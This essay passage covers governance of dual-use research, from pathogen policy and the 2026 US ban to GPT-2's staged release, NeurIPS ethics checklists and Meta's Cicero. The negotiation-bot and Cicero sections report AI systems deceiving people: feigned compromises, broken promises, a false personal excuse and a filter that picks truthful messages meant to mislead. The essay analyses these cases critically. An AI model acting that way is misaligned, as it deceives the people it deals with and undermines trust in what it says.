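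The facts support this reading better as an account of the effect than of the motive. Berg's first worry was about his own staff, years before there was any bill. Asking the director of NIH to set up a committee would also be an odd way to keep the government out, although a committee at a friendly funder is much easier to live with than a statute. The scientists were probably frightened and also preferred to write the rules themselves. In hindsight, a strict law might have prevented a good deal of research while adding little safety, but nobody could have known that in 1976.

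### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that is dangerous to people but spreads poorly among them. In 2011 a team in the Netherlands and another in the United States submitted papers on altered forms of the virus that could pass through the air between mammals. The teams hoped to learn which genetic changes might allow a pandemic, so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses. Critics doubted that this knowledge would help much, and feared that the altered virus could escape or that someone would use the papers to recreate it.

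Virologists had faced a similar dispute in 2005, when a team published its reconstruction of the flu virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the team gave historical curiosity as a motive and added late in revision that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. They see the same justification in the H5N1 papers. The late addition to the 1918 paper suggests that nobody had required the researchers to state the benefit and weigh it against the danger before they began, though it doesn't prove that the benefit was imaginary.

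In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, recommended that the H5N1 teams publish their general conclusions but leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this. Early in 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments to allow time for discussion, and they extended it to about a year. Meanwhile the two teams revised their papers. The board reviewed the revisions and reversed its advice a few months after first giving it, and both papers came out in 2012.

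The alarm came much later in the research than in the 1970s. Pollack objected while Berg could still change his plans, but the advisory board was reading about viruses that already existed. The board could influence only who learned to make them, and even that was difficult because reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Health laboratories that tracked bird flu also had a good claim to the details, and there was no established way to share them only with those laboratories.

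As far as anyone knows, the flu researchers kept to their pause. Conditions again favoured one, because few laboratories were equipped for the work and many of those depended on NIH. The danger was also easy to imagine, since everyone knew what a flu pandemic was. But the two teams gave up less than it seemed, because they had already finished the experiments that caused the dispute.

A defender of self-regulation can say that the researchers stopped, listened to criticism and gave governments time to think. A sceptic can reply that they stopped only after a government panel intervened, and that the researchers themselves decided when to start again. If the researchers were trying to prevent outside control, they were less successful than the scientists at Asilomar. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces more than a decade of American rules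 to the publications of 2012.

### Rules attached to money

The new rules began that same year with the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), which required federal agencies to regularly review the research they funded or conducted on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its stated aim was to preserve the benefits of research while minimising the risk of misuse, so misuse, which had been missing from Asilomar, was now the main subject. A further policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions their own duties.

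Later in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before paying for them. The flu researchers couldn't end this pause whenever they chose, as they could with their own earlier one, but a laboratory with private money could continue the experiments.

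By the 2020s the rules had become hard to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes some rules that applied only to certain pathogens and others that applied only to federally funded work. Some were requirements, while others were guidance. The White House tried to simplify them by merging the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was issued on 6 May 2024 with an effective date of 6 May 2025, which left institutions a year to prepare.

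They prepared, but the new system barely started. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen or toxin more harmful. It also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its instructions for following that policy and stopped accepting new applications for such research.

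In June NIH went further, ending support for these projects in "countries of concern" and in other countries without adequate oversight, and suspending the rest, according to a University of Maine notice to its researchers. The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. That month the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

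### The ban of July 2026

The U.S. government's replacement policy came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It forbids federal agencies to fund dangerous projects, whereas earlier policies required officials to review them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition. The ban covers research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the results could seriously harm society. The policy drops the old list of 15 agents and can apply to any pathogen.

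A project that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get money, after several steps:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project could fall under the policy and attests to the decision in writing.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, analyse its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for making sure that no forbidden research takes place.
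4. A single independent review body for the whole government examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides.

Members of the review body must have no conflicts of interest, and together they must have expertise in security, law enforcement and ethics as well as biology. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. This is the closest any arrangement since 1974 has come to external oversight.

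Oversight still starts with researchers judging their own work. A scientist who doesn't recognise a danger, or prefers not to, will attest that there isn't one. The funding agency checks these statements for projects it is considering, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of those that report no danger. This should discourage lying, but it will do less to catch honest mistakes, because an auditor from the same field might have the same blind spot.

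The penalties are severe, and researchers can also lose funding if they fail to recognise and report forbidden results they didn't expect, so the safest response may be to avoid the subject. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice.

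His uncertainty is understandable. The seven outcomes are quite specific, but whether the ban applies also depends on the work's potential for "significant negative societal consequences", which, under a footnote, officials should weigh against the possible benefit of new medical products. Two careful reviewers could therefore classify the same experiment differently. Huxiu also reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

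The argument about wording reflects a disagreement about whether the research protects anyone. When the president signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the research "does not protect us from pandemics". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, welcomed parts of the order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* but warned that it threatened research essential to preparing for pandemics. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) had the same fear about the new policy. A ban would do little harm if Bhattacharya is right, but it could leave people less protected against the next outbreak if the specialists are right. The absence of a pandemic would not show which side is correct.

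The policy also has gaps. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as using software to design a new pathogen, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, although a group of officials is to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, and warns that refusing may affect their eligibility later. It acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) had already noted that federal rules do not cover most privately funded research.

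The new system is also not fully running yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and guidance for institutions by 17 November, but neither NIH nor the White House appears to have announced either by early December. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. Some projects have now been on hold for about a year and a half, longer than either pause that scientists imposed on themselves.

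NIH is also preparing to retire the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposed a broader policy covering toxins and naturally occurring pathogens as well as genetically modified organisms. It would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH doesn't fund. Public comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. Biosafety committees at the institutions doing the research would still handle much of the everyday supervision.

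## How AI researchers tried to restrain publication: GPT-2 and conference ethics rules

American officials can restrict research on dangerous viruses by withholding funding. No such authority oversaw AI researchers, and those who worried about misuse focused mostly on publication. The best-known attempt began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. Conferences began adding their own rules in 2020. A fair test of each measure is whether it changed or stopped any project.

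### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could write a page or more of coherent text, although people usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) predicted that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

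OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure" that withholding the full GPT-2 model was "the right decision today", and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce it. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing weaker versions of a model first to watch for misuse before releasing the strongest. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

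| 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model as good as this version |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. According to OpenAI, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first selected some of the samples, as a propagandist presumably would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained GPT-2 on four extremist or radical ideologies, and the resulting models could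 write propaganda for each.

Detecting the text proved difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. At a 5% error rate, a platform checking a million human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%.

OpenAI found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but it found no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of actual misuse. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because spammers don't announce which software they use and a developer can't watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

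By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule. It said it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay therefore served more to demonstrate the process than to prevent misuse.

### Replication and the charge of hype

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own version of the full GPT-2 model and published its weights before November. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they did this with no previous experience of language modelling, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. They argued that many others could train such a model, and that these models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text.

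Copying GPT-2 was easier for them, however, because they could adapt the published code of Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. Still, a criminal gang could have downloaded the same code, and a well-funded one could have afforded the $50,000.

Some people did follow OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy also trained a replication but did not release it. In *Addendum*, he reasoned that even an imperfect copy might save someone a lot of computing in building a better model. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, which develops language software, and Grover's team had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. These are the clearest cases in which the GPT-2 decision changed other people's projects, although Grover's team published its largest model within months.

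The decision may also have encouraged people to replicate GPT-2. Clark (2024), one of the OpenAI staff who announced the model, suspects in *Import AI 375* that an ordinary open release would have led to fewer replications, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

Other critics doubted OpenAI's sincerity. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites Zachary Lipton's suggestion that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. OpenAI probably added to the suspicion by giving selected journalists a demonstration of a model that most researchers couldn't examine. But the charge of hype is weaker than the charge of futility, because a company that wanted only headlines had little reason to spend nine months on partnerships and follow-up reports.

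Another defence of withholding GPT-2 didn't depend on the model being dangerous. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that if much more harmful systems are coming soon, it may be worth developing careful publication habits before anyone needs them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* similarly argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

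OpenAI later seemed to disown part of this. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", from a time when the company expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his response that none of the caution rested on that expectation, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. The 2019 announcement supports him, since it discusses spam and fake news but not a sudden jump. Brundage feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution and require them to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

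Clark is harder on the original forecast than Brundage is, and for different reasons. He writes that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly much later and with far better systems. The list left out the most disruptive use up to 2024, which was mass-producing poor-quality writing to make money online. He also regrets that the team ran no experiment on impersonation before warning about it. He estimates that training such a model cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later, a fall so steep that a nine-month delay could not do much.

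OpenAI postponed the release of one model and influenced a few others. It did not give up any research, and it soon offered customers a more capable successor.

### From smaller versions to restricted access

OpenAI dealt with the problem of unseen misuse by no longer releasing its best models. From June 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an API, which let customers send text to a model on the company's servers. OpenAI could now see how people used the model and cut off their access. It reported that misuse through the API "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Withholding the model also cost the company much less than before, because it could charge for access without releasing it.

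Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving only a limited group access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder compares this with the GPT-2 decision but notes that the evidence differed, because the new model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that, according to *Behold Mythos!*, restricts users in an unprecedented way. Companies now stage releases more by who may use a model and with what safeguards than by the model's size. They have also written risk thresholds into their own safety rules.

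In each of these cases the developer decided what to release. OpenAI also chose the partners who tested GPT-2, and testers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers wouldn't have to worry about losing it.

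### Who gains more from a publication

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker first and the public later, once the maker has had time to repair it. Critics of the GPT-2 decision used the same comparison, and Gokaslan complained that delays in computer security often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison is a poor guide to AI. They propose working out separately how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In simplified form, a researcher would ask:

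1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other? If so, publishing it gives them little.
2. Could they use it? The least skilled can't, and the most skilled may not need it, so people in between gain most.
3. Would defenders have known anyway? A warning about an obvious danger adds nothing.
4. Is an effective defence possible, and would publication bring more people to work on it?
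5. Could defenders put it in place widely and at a bearable cost?

The last two questions have favorable answers for software flaws, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks and computers install it automatically. The answers are worse for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. The answers are worse still for nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

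Shevlane and Dafoe make an unusual exception to the first question. They say researchers should consider what attackers could discover for themselves, but not what another research team is about to publish. Each team should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

This matters to the university team with the fundraising chatbot, which assumed that fraudsters would have stolen 90% of the money anyway. If fraudsters could have stolen only 50% without help from any researcher, publishing would do more harm than good. The rule prevents each team from excusing itself by citing what the others publish. Its weakness is that other researchers may not follow it, in which case a team that holds back protects nobody. Gokaslan and Cohen thought roughly this was happening with OpenAI.

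### A persuasion technique has no patch

The rest of the framework applies well to persuasion. A government's propaganda agency could probably work out the chatbot team's method on its own, and a lone scammer couldn't do much with a technical paper. The paper would most help a gang that has a competent programmer but no researchers. If the team also published the trained weights, the lone scammer would benefit too, since Shevlane and Dafoe expect weights to be most useful to people who can't afford the training.

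On the other side, banks and charities already know about fraud, so the paper would hardly alert them to it. They might use the method to build a detector, but attackers can train their models to get past detectors. When Grover's developers ran its articles through a detection system, the articles that got through were harder to catch, unless the system had many of them to learn from. In fundraising, honest charities would also be using the method, so recognising its style wouldn't tell a bank which messages were fraudulent.

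A fake charity exploits people's willingness to respond to appeals for help. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar case, in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The trick works because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody would want them to stop. Donors could protect themselves from fake charities by ignoring every appeal, but real charities would then lose their support. General warnings may also do harm by making people distrust true information.

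Some protections would work, such as delaying a first payment to an unfamiliar account, but a bank doesn't need the team's training method to introduce a delay. On security alone, publishing the method would probably help fraudsters more than their victims. Publishing only the size of the effect is easier to defend, because it could persuade a bank to act and gives a fraudster less to copy. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar choice when it withheld most of its persuasion transcripts.

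Shevlane and Dafoe present their conclusion about AI as tentative and leave out benefits unrelated to security. The team would still have to count the money that real charities raised. The framework aids judgement, but nothing enforces it, so a researcher who answers the questions carelessly can still publish.

### Impact statements and checklists

Conferences have more power than a framework because they can reject papers. In AI they matter as much as journals do in other sciences, and NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the most important. In 2020 it began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Researchers who did theoretical work could write that they foresaw no such consequences, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

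The programme chairs reported that 13 papers went through a separate ethics review, which was for papers that had done well on technical grounds but had raised concerns. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. There were 9,467 submissions, so the chairs rejected about one paper in 2,400 on ethical grounds. The four were not necessarily cases of dual use, because ethical concerns can also include matters such as how researchers obtained their data.

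This partly passes the test, since some authors did have to change their papers. But the research was already complete, as it was when the US biosecurity board read the bird-flu manuscripts in 2011. AI researchers also commonly put their papers online before a conference decides whether to accept them, so a rejection may deny the authors some prestige without keeping the method from anyone.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, and by 2025 the organisers rejected any paper submitted without it. Authors had to say whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society and described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The organisers expected authors to mention any direct path to a harmful use, but didn't expect the inventor of a general training algorithm to discuss fake videos.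 The conference's ethics guidance mentions deceptive interactions that could lead to theft or fraud.

The chatbot team would clearly have to mention fake charities, and could then publish the method. The checklist might embarrass a team that hadn't thought about misuse, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk.

It also relies on authors to report things that could count against them. Since 2023, scientific publishers have similarly required authors to disclose when they use AI to help with their work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one to two percent do so in the fields where anyone has measured disclosure, despite widespread use. One reason may be that disclosure makes readers think less of a manuscript. An author who explains convincingly how a paper could be used for fraud takes a similar risk. The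 NeurIPS checklist is harder to evade, since everyone must answer it and reviewers can compare the answers with the paper.

### What language researchers say they do

A 2022 survey gives some idea of how researchers behave when no conference ethics rules apply. For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) questioned people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. They advertised the survey on Twitter, professional mailing lists and Reddit from April to the end of June. Of the 256 people who began the 23 questions, only 48 finished. Most of those worked in universities, and nearly all lived in Europe or North America.

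The researchers asked participants how they understood dual use, what harms they could imagine their own tasks causing, and what they did to prevent them. About 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Participants frequently named manipulation as a possible harm, including disinformation and attempts to polarise people. The largest group, almost 32%, took no steps to prevent misuse. Another 23% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, but didn't explain how they judged this.

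These percentages are rough, since each respondent accounts for about two percentage points. People who care about misuse were also probably more likely to finish the survey, so concern in the wider field may be lower than these percentages. Not everyone who finished was sympathetic, and one participant commented, "Please don't ruin science."

Participants mostly considered misuse while choosing an idea or writing a paper, and less after submitting it, but Kaffee and colleagues observe that harms are often easier to identify once a system exists. Only 37.5% of participants felt positive about their institutions' help in preventing misuse.

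Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into a checklist of eight questions, which they wanted conferences to add to their existing forms. Authors would say whether they had stated the intended use of what they made, and whether others could use it for:

- surveillance by companies or governments;
- military purposes;
- harming or oppressing people, especially marginalised groups;
- intentional manipulation, such as spreading disinformation.

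The remaining questions are whether the authors used any available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them to think about misuse, and whether its ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it.

Researchers who study persuasion will almost always answer yes to the checklist's question about manipulation. A researcher measuring how well people resist a chatbot would tick the same box as one training the chatbot to overcome that resistance, and neither would have to say what follows from the answer. Kaffee and colleagues fairly describe the checklist as a starting point for a conversation, and they don't report that it changed any project.

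Answering yes to the question about ethics boards requires more, but many researchers couldn't do so because boards mainly consider harm to participants. Kaffee and colleagues describe one attempt to fill this gap, an Ethics and Society Review board that Michael Bernstein and others proposed in 2021. It examines research proposals for harm to society, including malicious use. When Bernstein and his colleagues tried it, they found that the board's concerns influenced the proposals while researchers could still change what they planned to build.

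## Cicero, Meta's AI that negotiated with people in the game Diplomacy

In June 2017, Facebook's AI laboratory published a set of negotiating chatbots in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each player knew only what the items were worth to them, and each player's values added up to 10 points. The researchers first trained a model on 5,808 conversations between people. It gave in too easily, so they trained it further by rewarding it for the points it earned. The strongest version also simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, and chose the reply that led to the most points on average.

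These bots sometimes asked for worthless items and later gave them up as a "compromise". In one conversation, only the two hats had any value to the bot. It asked for the hats and four books, then conceded the books and finished with all 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The researchers had rewarded the bots for points, not honesty, and concluded that they had "learnt to deceive". They mentioned numerous cases but didn't say how often it happened. Against people, the strongest version averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, but it reached a deal in only 57% of conversations, compared with 77% for the version that just imitated people. The researchers had told the participants they were talking to other people.

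By 2022 Facebook's parent company had been renamed Meta. Mike Lewis, the lead author, was on a team there that built Cicero, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy. This time the researchers tried to make the system honest.

### How Cicero worked

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 key territories on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. A unit often can't advance without another unit's support, so players need allies. But no agreement is binding, and the rules allow lying.

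Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they joined a language model to a planning program. They trained the language model on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. During a game, Cicero went through four steps:

1. It predicted every player's move from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose a move for itself, and a move to propose to the player it was about to contact. The researchers called this pair of moves the intent.
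3. The language model wrote several messages that fitted the intent.
4. Filters removed unsuitable messages, and Cicero sent one of the rest.

Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message. At the end of the turn, it made the move it had planned most recently.

Cicero predicted players' moves by assuming that each player would try to raise their own score without straying too far from what people normally do. Imitating people was not enough for these predictions. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), a post announcing the system, gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad Cicero agreed to leave Paris. In the training data such messages followed real agreements, so a system that only imitated people might leave Paris even if this was a blunder.

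It used a similar balance for its own move, choosing the move *a* with the highest value of:

*u*(*a*) + λ log *τ*(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected share of the final score, from 0 to 1, and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversations. λ, which was 0.003, sets how much the conversations matter. Suppose Cicero has promised not to attack an ally, and people in that position are 100 times less likely to attack than to keep their word. This lowers the value of attacking in the formula by 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014, relative to keeping the promise. Cicero would still attack if doing so raised its expected share of the score by more than 1.4 percentage points. An average player's share is about 14%, so the formula discouraged betrayal only slightly.

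The planner considered moves the other player seemed likely to make and chose to propose the one that was best for Cicero. If that was an English unit supporting a French attack on Burgundy, the language model might ask England for the support. Sixteen classifiers then checked the message for nonsense, and other filters checked whether it fitted the intent and would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 human opponents. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. When Noam Brown, one of the researchers, started on the project in 2019, he expected it to take a decade, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*.

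### The claim that Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". This was difficult because the people in the training data often lied. To teach the language model to write messages that fit a plan, the researchers had to label each old message with a plan. They trained a second model to label each message with the moves it appeared to promise. Some senders had promised peace and then attacked, so using the moves they actually made as labels would have taught the language model to promise peace when Cicero was planning an attack.

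They also removed suspicious turns from that second model's training data. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how they estimated, for each turn, how likely the next one was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. In a small test, 97% of the resulting labels matched what the message said. During real games, the language model received Cicero's current plan in place of the label, so its messages were supposed to be true when it sent them.

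Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, and four colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and disputed the claim of honesty. Their 2023 survey, *AI Deception*, is a different work from the 2025 survey with the same short title. It describes these cases, among others:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised England protection there, and told Germany they could attack once England believed the promise.
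- Again as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence by claiming to have been on the phone with a girlfriend.

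Park and colleagues call the North Sea case "premeditated deception". Park also calls Cicero "a master of deception" in the New York Post article *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans*. Meta replied that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy, which is relevant to how dangerous Cicero was but not to whether it was honest.

Lewis had offered a more relevant defence when Meta announced Cicero, writing that it would never intentionally backstab an ally but sometimes changed its mind. This fits the design and could explain the broken agreements with England and Russia. Cicero could promise peace while planning peace, then receive a message from another player and calculate that attacking had become the better move. Promises about later turns were even weaker, because the planner chose moves only for the current turn and a model that imitated people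 filled in the rest.

Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it reassured England. That argument would be convincing for a human player but is less conclusive for Cicero, because Meta's researchers ran each conversation on a separate machine to save time, and the machines worked independently. The machine writing to England might have planned a defence while the one writing to Germany planned an attack. The message to England might also never have matched any plan, since the filter for such mismatches missed about a third of them in a test. The messages alone don't show which of these happened.

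England was misled in any case. An honest player whose plans change can warn an ally. Brown and colleagues added a rule that made Cicero contact other players when its plan involved supporting each other or attacking a common enemy, but they describe no rule that prompted it to warn an ally when its plan had turned hostile.

The girlfriend message is different because it was false from the start. The language model had learned from people who chat about their lives, and although the researchers had blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to stop it from inventing a personal life, this message got through. It probably wasn't strategic, since Cicero planned only moves on the board, but it could still have made the other player more certain that Cicero was human.

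Park and colleagues show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games in which Cicero played alongside two to four people. They asked the people to enter their intended moves before negotiating, and recorded Cicero's plans. Software then compared the plans, messages and final moves. A player counted as persuaded if they made a suggested move that they hadn't already planned.

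| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |

By this measure Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, although players suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. The counts of broken commitments are rough, because a check of the software found that only about half of the commitments it flagged were really broken, and that it missed more than a quarter of the broken ones. The players also knew a bot was taking part, which may have made them suspicious.

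"Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of Cicero by the low standard of human Diplomacy players, but it would not fit an agent that behaved the same way when someone relied on it to keep a contract.

### Misleading people without lying

An honest message could give away an attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to telling an opponent in rock-paper-scissors that you will play rock. They built a filter to prevent it, which worked as follows:

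1. The language model wrote eight possible messages.
2. For each one, Cicero predicted how the recipient would move after reading it.
3. It calculated its own expected score if it went ahead with its planned move.
4. If the scores differed enough, it discarded the three worst messages and sent one of the others at random.

Suppose Cicero, playing France, is about to move a fleet into the English Channel. If it sent a message mentioning the fleet, England would defend the Channel. If it instead asked what England thinks of Russia's last move, England would probably leave the Channel open. The filter discards the first message, so England receives a friendly question that contains nothing false and takes it as a sign of peace.

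This comes close to deception as Ward and three co-authors define it. England acts on the belief that France won't attack, but Cicero doesn't act on that belief. Intention is harder to establish, and a human player who withheld the same warnings might call it discretion. The filter removed warnings because of their effect on England, but it didn't search for the most misleading message among those that remained.

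Andrew Goff, a champion Diplomacy player who worked on the project, defended Cicero in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. He also said that Cicero performed better even when it announced its attacks, because other players would then trust its promises of peace. If so, it is odd that the team needed a filter to stop it from revealing its attacks. Expert players preferred the messages that the filter kept, but in only 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

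Outside the game, Cicero's message filter matters more than any single lie. It scores a message by how much the listener's likely next action would help the speaker. A fraudster with a good enough model of how donors respond could use the same method to choose which true statements to make about a charity.

### What Meta disclosed, and who reviewed the work

Brown and colleagues warn that conversational agents might learn to manipulate people, for example to defraud them of money. They recommend more research on safeguards before anyone uses the technology in the real world. The safeguards they mention include laws requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political conversations.

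The supplement then explains why Cicero didn't identify itself. The webDiplomacy site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but Meta did not tell Cicero's 82 opponents that these games included one. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and feared that players would treat a known bot differently. The fear was reasonable, because in an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to find the bot to attack it. After the Cicero games, the team told all the players and asked for permission before publishing their conversations.

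The players probably lost nothing more than a game, but they couldn't refuse to take part in an experiment they didn't know about. Wongkamjan and colleagues showed that an alternative was possible by telling players about the bot beforehand, paying them at least $70 a game, and getting approval from an ethics review board. Their experiment also supports Meta's worry about bias, because people told deliberate lies to Cicero far more often than to each other. Telling players would have made the original test less informative about how Cicero performs when nobody suspects it is a bot.

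Neither the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues nor the ethics section of its supplement names an ethics review board, though one may still have approved the work. Goff praised Meta's internal privacy controls, which included removing personal details from the training messages. The website's owners cooperated, but they were not disinterested reviewers, since Meta had rebuilt the site's dated interface for them. *Science* had outside experts assess the paper, as it does for any research article, but it received the manuscript on 15 September 2022, when Cicero had already been playing strangers for almost four weeks. Meta provided all the funding.

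Meta then released most of the system. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, gives the terms:

| Part of Cicero | Terms |
|---|---|
| Code | Free for almost any use, including commercial use |
| Trained models | Non-commercial use, with a password available by email |
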